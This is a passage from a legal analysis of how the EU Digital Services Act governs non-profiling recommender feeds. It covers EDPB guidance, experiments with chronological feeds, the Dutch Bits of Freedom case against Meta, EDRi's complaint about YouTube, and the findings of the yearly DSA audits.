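The six feeds raise questions about the viewer, but a recommender system may also evaluate the people who post. Suppose a platform gives each author a trust score and moves low-scoring authors' posts down an otherwise chronological feed. The GDPR lists "reliability" among the aspects that profiling can evaluate, and Article 38 does not specify whose profile it means, so on the wording alone this feed is based on profiling.

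A platform would answer that Article 38 exists to give viewers a choice, and Marta's feed contains no predictions about Marta. Without any measure of authors, the feed could also fill up with spam from accounts that post every minute. These are good practical reasons, but the text makes no exception for them. The DSA's term for a user, "recipient of the service", includes people who publish as well as people who read. A cautious platform could avoid evaluating authors by, for example, removing duplicate posts or limiting every account to ten posts a day.

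Children raise a similar problem. If a platform estimates that Lena, the girl with the false birth date, is a minor and therefore keeps violent videos out of her feed, it uses a prediction about her to decide what she sees, which looks like profiling. But Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that are accessible to minors to protect them, and the legislators can hardly have wanted Lena to lose that protection by turning off personalisation. The two articles are easiest to reconcile if the platform removes such videos from the non-profiling feed for everybody who has not shown that they are an adult, because it then does not need to estimate Lena's age. However, adults who do not want to prove their age would not see these videos either, which could discourage them from choosing that feed.

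It is also somewhat unclear how much profiling disqualifies a feed. Recital 94 calls for alternatives without profiling "for the main parameters" of a recommender system. A platform might conclude that it can keep profiling in a minor role, for instance to choose between two equally popular posts. But Article 38 does not mention main parameters, and a recital cannot narrow an article. The platform's reading would also invite disputes about what counts as minor. If thousands of posts have similar scores, for example, a tie-breaking rule can determine most of what a person sees.

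### What the platform may record while the option is on

A platform can offer a feed that is not based on profiling and still profile the user who reads it. Article 38 of the DSA does not address this, but the GDPR also applies. The EDPB concludes in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, that a platform "should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile the user" while the non-profiling option is active. Platforms should also present the options equally, not nudge users towards profiling, and respect their choices.

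According to the September 2025 draft, a platform could not lawfully go on profiling someone who had chosen the feed not based on profiling, either in case she returned to the personalised feed or to make later recommendations more accurate. If she switched back and forth several times in one day, the platform would have to stop profiling her each time she chose the non-profiled feed. It could store her current choice for as long as it needed to comply with the DSA, but should not keep a history of her earlier choices.

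Suppose Marta turns personalisation off for November and watches 60 chess videos that month. When she turns it on again in December, her feed should continue roughly from where it stood at the end of October, without a sudden increase in chess videos. A feed full of chess would be strong evidence that the platform had used her November viewing, unless she had also followed chess players or searched for them since. Researchers could test this with accounts they control.

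The guidelines do not require the platform to delete its record that Marta watched the videos. It may need the record to count views, pay creators or show her viewing history, but it must not use the record to profile her. The draft referred to profiling "for the purposes of future recommendations", so it is less clear whether the platform may profile her for personalised ads if she has separately agreed to them. The platform could argue that her consent covers using the chess videos for advertising even while they have no effect on her feed.

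The public consultation on the draft attracted 33 replies, 18 of them from companies and business associations (EDPB, 2026). Some respondents welcomed the equal presentation of the two options. In its submission, Meta opposed both equal presentation and the limit on collecting data, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains such rules.

Meta is right that no article states these requirements in these words. The EDPB derives them from the principle of data minimisation and from Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their products and default settings. The board's argument is convincing for data that a platform collects only to personalise a feed. Once a person has turned personalisation off, the platform no longer needs that data, and the hope that she will change her mind is a weak reason to keep collecting it. Meta's objection is stronger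 against the demand for equal presentation, because a platform can design a fair screen in many ways and the GDPR does not prescribe one.

The draft went further, stating that platforms may use a profiling-based recommender system only after the user has chosen it. New users would then have to pick a feed before seeing one, and profiling could not be the default. This would impose through the GDPR a requirement that the legislators left out of the DSA. The draft's position follows easily if the platform's legal basis is consent, but it is harder to defend if the platform relies on legitimate interests, which do not require the user to agree first.

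The guidelines do not bind courts, and they divide enforcement awkwardly. The Commission can act if the option itself uses profiling. If it does not, but the platform secretly keeps building a profile, the case would usually go to the Irish data protection authority.

### What changes when people switch

The largest experiment on chronological feeds took place before the DSA existed. Andrew Guess and other academics, working with researchers at Meta, recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in the United States. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual feed. They published the results in *Science* in 2023.

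People used the platforms less with the chronological feed. Volunteers who kept the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than the average user, which was about a fifth less than the volunteers with the usual feed. On Instagram, the chronological group spent about a tenth less time than the comparison group.

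The chronological feeds also contained more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, though from a low level. Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or political knowledge.

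Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta changed its usual algorithm during the study, as part of emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, so the increase in untrustworthy sources may have been larger than it would normally be. Facebook's feed in 2020 also consisted mostly of posts from friends, groups and pages that people had chosen. Switching to a chronological feed today may change more of what a person sees, because platforms now recommend far more content from strangers.

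A 2023 experiment on X produced a different result. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately. They published the study in *Nature* in 2026.

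Participants who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their opinions became more conservative. They were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about seven points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

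The researchers suggest that the asymmetry arose because X's algorithm showed people more conservative content and some of them began to follow conservative activists. These people still followed the activists after turning the algorithm off, so the activists' posts appeared in their chronological feeds.

This finding matters for the most common non-profiling feed, a list of the newest posts from followed accounts. Such a feed passes the legal test, but a user who has spent years with a personalised feed will have found many of those accounts through profiling, and Article 38 does not require the platform to undo that. The finding also strengthens the case for offering the choice when people first open an account, as the EDPB's draft proposed, since a later choice may change less. However, it comes from a single study of X in one country, and X has since changed its algorithm.

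Experiments of this kind compare individuals, so they cannot show what would happen to a public debate if everyone switched. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. Their model separates what users see from how they react to it, and they fitted it to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. When all the simulated users had a chronological feed, they retweeted modestly less but spread their attention over more sources. Different groups of politicians and outlets also shared more of their audience, which the researchers interpret as less segregation.

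These results are best treated as a hypothesis. The simulated level of segregation tracked the real one only moderately well from month to month (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.86 for engagement). The model also assumes that users never retweet a politician or outlet they did not retweet the month before, although a change of feed might affect whether they discover new sources. Finally, the simulation produced the full effect by switching all users at once, whereas under Article 38 each user decides individually.

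### How many people choose the option

The DSA's reporting rules require platforms to publish their monthly user numbers in the EU and a great deal about content moderation, but not how many people use the non-profiling option. Outsiders therefore depend on what a company chooses to disclose, or on surveys in which people may misremember their settings.

If 2% of TikTok's 135.9 million monthly users in the EU had turned personalisation off, that would be about 2.7 million people. The option would still have almost no effect on what Europeans as a whole see on TikTok.

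A single percentage would also be hard to interpret. If few people use the option, the rest may be happy with the personalised feed, may have tried the alternative and found it dull, or may not know it exists. To distinguish these cases, a platform would have to report how many people opened the setting, how many changed it and how many of those were still using the option a month later. The EDPB's draft advice against keeping a history of users' choices makes the last figure harder to produce. But a platform can count changes as they happen without recording who made them, and an experiment with a few thousand volunteers would answer the remaining questions.

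## Making the option easy to find and lasting

A platform can offer a feed that doesn't use profiling but hide it in a menu, or return users to the personalised feed the next time they open the app. Article 27(3) of the DSA governs where platforms put the control for choosing a feed, and Article 25 forbids interfaces that manipulate users' choices.

### Where the switch has to be

Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several options for a recommender system must let users select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the section of the interface where the platform ranks the information. Article 38 applies in addition to Article 27, so very large platforms must make the non-profiling option just as accessible.

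If Marta is reading the comments under a video, she should be able to change their order there, not only in her account settings. Article 27 sets no maximum number of taps. A drop-down list at the top of the feed clearly complies, but a setting three menus away clearly does not. An unlabelled icon that opens such a list is harder to judge. If Article 27 does not cover search engines, as Freshfields concludes, Google Search and ChatGPT need not put the control beside the results.

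Article 27(3) does not expressly state how long a choice must last. That became the main question in a Dutch case against Meta.

### Dark patterns and the exemption for other laws

Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to recital 67, a design can do this "either on purpose or in effect", so nobody has to prove that the company meant to mislead users. Article 25(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices, such as repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made.

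Article 25(2) exempts practices already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Data protection authorities therefore handle a consent screen with a bright "Agree" button and a barely visible "Refuse", while consumer law applies to a marketplace that falsely tells shoppers an offer ends in ten minutes.

The scope of the exemption depends on what "covered" means. The directive applies to most dealings between businesses and consumers, and the GDPR to most uses of personal data. If the exemption applied wherever either law does, Article 25 would prohibit almost nothing on a commercial platform. The legislators presumably did not intend that, so it makes more sense to exempt only practices that those laws actually regulate.

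A platform that puts people back on a personalised feed could argue that the exemption applies because profiling involves personal data. But the choice it interferes with comes from Article 38 of the DSA, and the GDPR has no rule about where to put the switch for it. Claimants can also avoid the dispute by relying on Article 27(3), which has no such exemption.

### The design Bits of Freedom complained about

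Meta has offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022, more than a year before the DSA required it to offer an option not based on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, objected that people had trouble finding these feeds and could not keep them selected.

Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract of its summons, describes how users reached other feeds on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that it led to other feeds. The iPhone app had a small "v" next to the words "For you". Facebook users had to open a separate menu.

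Instagram switched from the chronological feed back to the personalised one when users closed the app. Users also had to return to the personalised feed to read their direct messages. They could sort one post's comments by newest first, but the next post's comments were back in the profiled order. Someone who opened the app ten times a day and needed two taps to switch would have made 7,300 taps a year to keep a chronological feed.

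Bits of Freedom (2025) attributes the design to Meta's interest in a feed where it can show as many behaviour-based ads as possible. In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. This supports the idea that Meta has a financial motive, but it cannot show why Meta's designers made these particular decisions.

Bits of Freedom had first complained to Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator in April 2025, and part of the complaint went on to the Commission, as Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*. Then the Dutch government fell, and the country scheduled an election for 29 October. Bits of Freedom explained in a Tech Policy Press interview, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, that it could no longer wait for the Commission.

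It sent Meta a formal demand on 1 August, and their lawyers met on 20 August without result. On 8 September it sued on behalf of Dutch users, estimating that there were about 9.9 million on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram. It wanted Meta to stop undoing users' choices, remember those choices and make the option easy to reach. It also asked for a "Profiled" label above every profiled feed, better information about the main parameters and a pop-up telling users about the alternative. It sought €250,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €100 million.

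### The ruling of 2 October 2025

The Amsterdam District Court heard the case in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters. *The Bits of Freedom Ruling* (Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters, 2025) points out that the judge in such a case assesses the claim's likelihood of success without full fact-finding, so later main proceedings could end differently.

The judge looked at each screen separately. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives the findings on whether users could reach the option directly and easily:

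| Screen | Where the option was | Accessible enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home page, iPhone and web | Next to "For you" | Yes |
| Instagram home page, Android | Behind the logo | No |
| Instagram comments | Next to "For you" | Yes |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Behind a label, or visible only after swiping | No |
| Facebook home page | In a separate menu | No |
| Facebook comments | Above the comments | Yes |
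| Facebook Reels | Nowhere | No |

Meta argued that a search page was the alternative for Facebook Reels, but the judge did not accept search as a substitute for a recommender system. Even on the screens that complied, Meta did not preserve the user's choice.

Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the judge's reasoning that users must take an active step to choose a feed without profiling, and that it is implausible that they mean to reverse that choice by opening another part of the app. The judge found that asking them to choose again at every visit does not fit the wording of Article 27(3). It also "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy", which made the reset a dark pattern under Article 25. Both findings drew on the freedom to gather information, which the judge considered essential to an election.

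The court's reading of Article 27(3), that a user's choice must last, is better than the narrower reading a platform could argue for, that users need only be able to operate the switch at any time, even if it resets every morning. The article refers to the user's "preferred option", and a platform has hardly accepted a preference if it discards the choice when the user looks at their messages.

The judge gave Meta two weeks to make choices last across sections and after a restart, and to make the option directly accessible on the four screens that had failed. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The orders bound only Meta's Irish company, which provides the services in Europe, and covered only users in the Netherlands. The judge dismissed the claims against the American parent and a Dutch sales subsidiary.

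Bits of Freedom did not get the labels, the pop-up or the information about parameters. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the ruling as still allowing Meta to nudge people towards the personalised feed. That can only be true of mild nudges, because recital 67 of the DSA treats nudging as a dark pattern where it impairs people's choice.

### Meta's objections and three more months

Meta answered that it had already made major changes to comply with the DSA, according to PYMNTS. In court it had argued that any orders should last only until the election, because the matter would not be urgent afterwards. It also said the orders required radical changes to its platforms, which would take at least six to twelve months.

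Fabbri considers these two arguments inconsistent and infers that Meta did not intend to comply at all. Accepting both would have meant no changes before the election and no duty to make them afterwards. But defendants often put forward several arguments in case one fails, so making both arguments is weak evidence of what Meta intended.

Both sides misjudged how long the work would take. Bits of Freedom had said Meta could make the necessary adjustments to its interface and settings in two weeks, and pointed out that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already remembered such choices. Meta needed about 14 weeks, roughly half the shortest period it had first mentioned.

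After appealing, Meta asked the court to suspend the orders until 31 January 2026. It said that the changes affected the core of its systems, that it had to test them for privacy and security, and that Apple and Google had to approve the new apps. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), a judgment of 28 October, suspended the orders until 31 December, three months after the first ruling. Bits of Freedom had argued for a quicker temporary solution, but the judges thought it would save little time and carry much greater risks. They did not reconsider whether Meta had broken the law, because at that stage only an obvious error in the first ruling could have affected their decision.

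Meta still had the old interface in place when the Dutch voted the next day. Bits of Freedom had rushed to sue because of the election, but the ruling did not affect it.

Meta told the court that it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) confirms that Dutch users could now keep a feed of only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, but describes the compliance as partial. About 4% of users would not see the changes until mid-March because Meta was still fixing bugs. Based on the user numbers in the summons, that is roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram, with some overlap.

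### The appeal and the Supreme Court

Meta had appealed against the finding that it broke the DSA, but withdrew those objections one working day before the hearing on 26 January, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). Meta told the judges that it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in main proceedings, so Bits of Freedom was premature in concluding from the withdrawal that the changes were permanent.

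The judgment of 10 March by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) is therefore mostly about urgency and penalties. Meta argued that the urgency had ended with the election. The judges answered that a claim to stop a continuing breach of the DSA, and to protect people's freedom to gather information, is urgent by nature. Bits of Freedom sued more than three years after Instagram's chronological feed became available, so on this reasoning a claimant could call almost any lasting breach urgent.

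The judges conceded that the original two-week deadline had been unrealistic. They refused Meta more time for the remaining 4%, which they called a small percentage but a significant number of people.

Bits of Freedom lost its own appeal on the "v" symbol. It had argued that people do not realise the symbol opens a list of other feeds, but the judges found it sufficiently plausible that users recognise a common sign for a drop-down menu. So an option can be "easily accessible" without a written label. The judges did not rule on the complaint that people who chose the chronological feed lost important functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific claim to it. It remains undecided whether a platform may make the alternative less convenient in this way.

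Bits of Freedom asked for a maximum penalty of €100 million, but the court raised it only from €5 million to €10 million. The court considered €5 million too weak an incentive given Meta's finances and how soon Meta would reach it. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50. If the unfinished rollout counts as a breach, the penalties from 1 January to 15 March would come to €7.4 million, more than the old maximum. The court did not decide whether Meta owed any of this. Even the full €10 million is less than half an hour of Meta's revenue, so bad publicity or the prospect of action by the Commission may have mattered to Meta at least as much.

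Meta said it was confident it complied with the DSA and would challenge the ruling in "full scale" proceedings, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not re-examine the facts. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the orders still stand.

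Fabbri expects that a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent on Articles 27 and 38 across the EU, though the precedent may be narrower. Meta had dropped its objections on those articles before the March judgment, so the Supreme Court may have little to review beyond urgency, penalties and procedure. A full answer on how long a choice must last is more likely to come from the main proceedings.

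In August, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) that its staff had used Meta's platforms more than ever in the preceding months, just to check whether the company was carrying out the orders.

### Why a Dutch court could decide

Meta's strongest argument was that the issue was a matter for the Commission and other European regulators, "not for courts in individual countries". The legislators gave the Commission sole public responsibility for Article 38, partly so that the largest platforms would face one supervisor with one interpretation. If courts in 27 member states ordered different designs, Meta might have to maintain 27 versions of Instagram.

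But the Commission's exclusive powers concern public supervision, such as investigations and fines. The DSA is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national implementing law, and civil courts can apply it in disputes between private parties. The Dutch government took this view in *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (Kathmann, Karremans and Van Marum, 2025), an exchange between a member of parliament and two ministers. The ministers relied on Article 21, which leaves people free to go to court, and Article 90, which opens the way to collective actions. They also denied that the Netherlands now had a stricter national standard, saying the judge had only interpreted the existing European one.

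DSA Observatory's *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* also cites Article 54, on compensation, and Article 86, which lets organisations act for users. It cautions that private parties cannot enforce every duty equally well. In general, they can rely on an EU rule directly if it is clear, precise and unconditional. Otherwise they need a basis in national law, such as breach of contract.

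Article 27(3) is a good candidate for private enforcement because it requires a particular function in a particular place. A judge can see whether Instagram remembers a setting. Article 35 requires very large platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against systemic risks but leaves them far more freedom, so a judge would find it much harder to decide which measures against disinformation a platform should have taken. Husovec, in *The DSA Newsletter #6*, thinks private parties cannot enforce Article 35, while *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* includes it among the provisions that could play a key role in private cases.

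National courts had already decided other private cases under the DSA. In July 2024 Danny Mekić, the researcher whose account X had secretly restricted, won what Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes as the first award of damages under the law. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued a preliminary injunction ordering X to give the organisation Democracy Reporting International access to public data before the German election (Holznagel, 2025, *Berlin court rules on Art. 40(12) DSA*). According to EU Law Analysis, it was still unclear from the case law in February 2026 whether individuals can enforce the DSA against very large platforms. The Court of Justice has final authority over that question, so these national rulings do not settle it.

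The court had jurisdiction to rule only for the Netherlands. EU law normally requires claimants to sue a company in its home country, which for Meta's European services is Ireland. They can also sue in the country where unlawful conduct causes harm, but a court there generally deals only with the harm in its own territory. Bits of Freedom had in any case sued on behalf of Dutch users. An Instagram user in Vienna therefore has no claim under these orders, although the article that the Amsterdam court considered Meta to have breached also applies in Austria. The user could ask an Austrian court to follow the Dutch reasoning, but that court could disagree.

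A private case can be very fast, but also expensive. Bits of Freedom had a ruling 24 days after it sued, while the Commission, according to Fabbri, had still not given an official interpretation of Article 27(3) by the summer of 2026. But when Bits of Freedom asked the appeal court to make Meta pay its full legal costs, it received €4,697, which is unlikely to cover much of a legal team's work. Few individual users could risk such costs over the order of their feed.

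### YouTube's blank home page

The EDRi network's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), filed in March with Belgium's Digital Services Coordinator, describes tests of YouTube's website and Android app in February.

EDRi found that people can get YouTube recommendations without profiling only by switching off YouTube History, which records the videos they have watched. This takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. None of the screens mentions a recommender system without profiling, so users have to already know that the history setting controls it. They see a warning that switching it off may limit "more personalised experiences across Google services". The app also labels the history "paused", which makes the choice look temporary.

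The home page then goes blank, except for a permanent prompt to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks. YouTube still recommends other videos beside the one a person is watching. EDRi presumes that these recommendations do not rely on profiling, but its tests do not establish this. YouTube also lists searches, subscriptions and likes among its signals, and it could use some of them for profiling even without a watch history.

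The argument under Article 27(3) is the most straightforward, because a setting that is seven steps away and has an unrelated name is neither directly nor easily accessible. Google could reply that the history is the natural place for the control, since YouTube cannot profile people by a record it does not keep. That explains why switching off the history changes the recommendations, but not why people have to accept profiling to be able to find last week's video again. YouTube could keep the list for the user without using it in the ranking.

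EDRi argues that Article 38 requires an option without profiling for each recommender system, and that a blank home page does not provide one. Google might answer that an empty page involves no profiling, and that people can still search or open their subscriptions. EDRi has the better argument, because it is doubtful that a blank page counts as an option under Article 38, but no court appears to have decided the point.

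The claim under Article 25 is less certain than it was against Meta. Google uses the YouTube History screens to ask people what it may do with their personal data, so it has a better argument that the GDPR already covers those screens. EDRi also relies on Article 25(3) against the permanent prompt, but that paragraph only empowers the Commission to issue guidelines and prohibits nothing. EDRi infers from Articles 25 and 27(3) together that users must be able to set the feed without profiling as their default. It acknowledges that this is not explicit in the DSA, but the Amsterdam court's finding that a choice must last supports the inference.

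EDRi cites a 2022 study for the Commission as evidence that such designs affect people. In the study, average users made choices inconsistent with their preferences 47% of the time, and vulnerable users did so 51% of the time. These figures suggest a modest difference between the two groups, but without the rate on a neutral screen, they do not show how much of the problem the design caused.

EDRi asks for a control on the YouTube home page that works independently of the user's history, such as a drop-down list beside the search bar. It wants the choice to apply on all the user's devices and last until the user changes it. It also wants the home page to offer recommendations without profiling, such as the most-watched videos of the past hour, day or week, and to stop prompting users to switch back. EDRi names LinkedIn as a model because its users can choose between "Most relevant first"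 and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed.

The Belgian authority cannot order any of this itself, because only the Commission supervises compliance with Article 38. EDRi therefore asked the authority to use Article 65(2) of the DSA, which lets a national coordinator ask the Commission to examine a suspected breach by a very large platform.

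## What the yearly audits check and what they miss

Complaints and lawsuits depend on outsiders noticing a problem, but Article 37 of the DSA also requires an independent audit of each very large platform at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the platform complies with its duties, including those on recommender systems and ads. Auditors can inspect code, read internal documents and question staff, which Bits of Freedom and EDRi could not do. The published reports suggest that auditors have rarely used this access to test how feeds and ads behave.

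### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. To limit the conflict of interest, Article 37(3) excludes a firm that has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or has audited the platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row. It also bars fees that depend on the result. A firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason not to be much stricter than its competitors.

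The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements the DSA:

1. The platform describes its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance, and its relevant algorithms. It must also give the auditor access to data, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises.
2. The auditor works out where breaches or undetected errors are most likely and sets criteria for each duty, based on the information from the platform.
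3. The auditor examines the controls and other evidence. It must run tests, including on algorithms, if it has reasonable doubts about compliance or considers tests necessary. Any samples must be representative, and the platform may not interfere in choosing them.
4. The auditor writes a report with a conclusion on each duty.
5. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has one month to respond in an "audit implementation report". It must explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it refuses and what it will do instead.
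6. The platform publishes the audit report within three months, leaving out confidential information. The Commission can take the results into account in its supervision, as EUR-Lex explains, but they do not bind it.

The second step gives platforms considerable influence over how auditors read the law. According to EY's *Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024), YouTube treats the advertiser as the payer even when an agency pays, because the advertiser reimburses the agency. This is economically defensible, but it removes the most common case in which Article 26 would require a platform to name a separate payer. EY used this definition and concluded that YouTube complied. EY also checked important screens for manipulative design and reported finding none that departed from Google's internal policies, which are a different standard from Article 25.

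Auditors also decide how large a failure has to be before it counts. In its YouTube audit, EY required each control to work for at least 95% of the period, with an error rate of no more than 5%, although it could also object to a smaller failure that was serious by nature. Over a full year, a control could be out of action for 18 days without crossing that threshold. Some tolerance makes sense for handling complaints on time, but it is much harder to accept for the ban on ads that use sensitive data, where a 5% error rate would mean 50,000 errors per million ads.

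### What the verdicts mean

An auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must reach each conclusion with high but not absolute certainty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform negative.

Accountants also issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The delegated regulation does not list this as a possible verdict and only requires auditors to explain why they could not reach one. Auditors have used the term anyway, and KPMG (2025) lists disclaimers among the results of the first round of audits.

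A negative conclusion should therefore mean that the auditor has good evidence of a breach, while a disclaimer means that the auditor does not know whether there was one. The published reports do not always distinguish between them.

### Four reports on three duties

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, which platforms published at the end of 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report independently and recorded how the auditor had checked each duty, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

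| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User control over recommender systems (Articles 27(3) and 38) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the control existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
| No ads based on profiling for minors (Article 28(2)) | Stated that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users state | Gave a disclaimer on the wider duty to protect minors |
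| No ads based on profiling with sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Checked a list of the data that Google allows for targeting | Noted that a contract makes the data controller responsible for campaign data | Tested that TikTok blocks ads containing forbidden keywords |

EY saw YouTube's recommendations change and concluded that the options had an influence, but did not say how much. This kind of comparison cannot show whether a feed uses no profiling or only slightly less than before. Even the blank home page that EDRi (2026) complained about would count as proof that the control works.

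EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although the apps differ. In both, EY found the control "directly and easily accessible". In October 2025 the Amsterdam judge examined the two services screen by screen and found that four of the seven screens failed that requirement. Meta may have changed the apps after the audited period, which ended in 2024, but an auditor who inspects "the service" as a whole can also easily overlook a missing button in Facebook Reels.

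KPMG was more cautious about TikTok. It wrote that it was "not able to determine" whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. This difficulty arises on every platform because engineers constantly modify and retrain recommender systems, so a setting that works on the day of the inspection may not work a month later.

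The public report on YouTube gives neither a figure for "reasonable accuracy" about minors nor the method behind it. For Meta, EY defined "reasonable certainty" about age as the age a user states. Under that definition, Lena, the girl with the false birth date, would count as an adult even if the platform's safety software had identified her as a child. Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors, which avoids any argument about what counts as profiling but does not help Lena. KPMG did not assess how well TikTok recognises children, because the Commission was already investigating TikTok's protection of minors.

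The checks on sensitive data mostly concerned what advertisers are allowed to select, upload or write. The YouTube check went furthest, as EY read the code that uses the list of permitted data and confirmed that lawyers had reviewed the list. But none of these checks would reliably catch an ad like the depression clinic's, where the platform's delivery system picks the audience and the text might not contain any forbidden words.

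### Honest doubts and thin evidence

Solarova and colleagues noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not check something, while EY's reports contained positive conclusions with little supporting evidence. If this is a general pattern, an auditor can protect its client by writing less about what it could not check.

Four reports from two firms are too few to show that. KPMG made all the admissions, perhaps because it was stricter or because TikTok kept worse records. The researchers read only the public versions, so the missing accuracy figures may be in confidential annexes. They could not verify that the auditors had done what they described, and thought interviews were probably impossible because auditors sign confidentiality agreements. They also studied only the first round, when auditors had no earlier DSA reports to learn from. Their more specific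 criticisms are better supported. For example, the report itself shows that Meta relied on stated age, which does not test whether Meta recognises children who lie about their age, whatever the confidential annexes contain.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), based on most of the first reports, also criticizes auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to assess the risks of recommender systems in any depth. This is partly professional habit. The firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that relies on financial auditing techniques such as inspecting records, watching procedures and interviewing managers. These techniques work well for a company's accounts because rules such as requiring two signatures on a payment normally stay the same from day to day.

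The DSA is also to blame because it sets no percentage for "reasonable certainty". An accounting firm that chose 80% would in effect be making law, so the Commission is better placed to choose the figure. But an auditor can measure how often a platform mistakes children for adults, and publish the result, without a legal threshold.

### The second round

Platforms published most of the second reports in late November and early December 2025. In a review in the journal Compact (2026), KPMG staff found that 19 services had received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat a fully positive one. But they also found that, on the individual duties, the share of negative conclusions had fallen from 11% to 6%, while the share of positive ones had risen from 72% to 79%. Much of the contrast arises because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion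 negative. A platform with 75 audited duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each would pass them all in only about one audit in a hundred.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) objects to this rule. EY, again the auditor, found that Google's five services had complied with 331 of 352 audited obligations (94%), but gave all five negative overall opinions. Google has a point, because one of Google Shopping's negative conclusions was for a missing summary of a single policy. The 94% is not a good measure either, since it gives that summary the same weight as the ban on profiling children for ads.

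For YouTube, Google lists no outstanding recommendation on Article 27 or 38. EY's only recommendation on Article 27 was that Google Maps should name "recency" as a parameter instead of referring to preferences and past activities. That would make the description clearer, but it does not concern how the system behaves. The 5% threshold had not changed. EY left Articles 25 to 28 out of its audit of Google Search, which is consistent with the view that Article 27 does not cover search engines. Nine months after the audited year ended in May 2025, EDRi needed seven steps to switch off profiled recommendations in YouTube's Android app.

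FTI Consulting's first audit report on X was relatively critical, with negative opinions even on matters the Commission was investigating. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, while the other platforms kept their auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons, such as price, but auditors who depend on platforms for work will have noticed that the change followed a critical report.

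BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) reaches positive conclusions on everything it covers in Articles 26, 27, 28 and 38. BDO mainly questioned X's staff and inspected documents and screens. For Article 27(3), it looked at the home page and saw the "For You" and "Following" tabs. It found the control for choosing between them directly and easily accessible, in a sentence identical, except for the platform's name, to one EY had written about Facebook a year earlier. For Article 38, BDO "ascertained" that every recommender system had an option without profiling, but the public version of the report describes no comparison of feeds.

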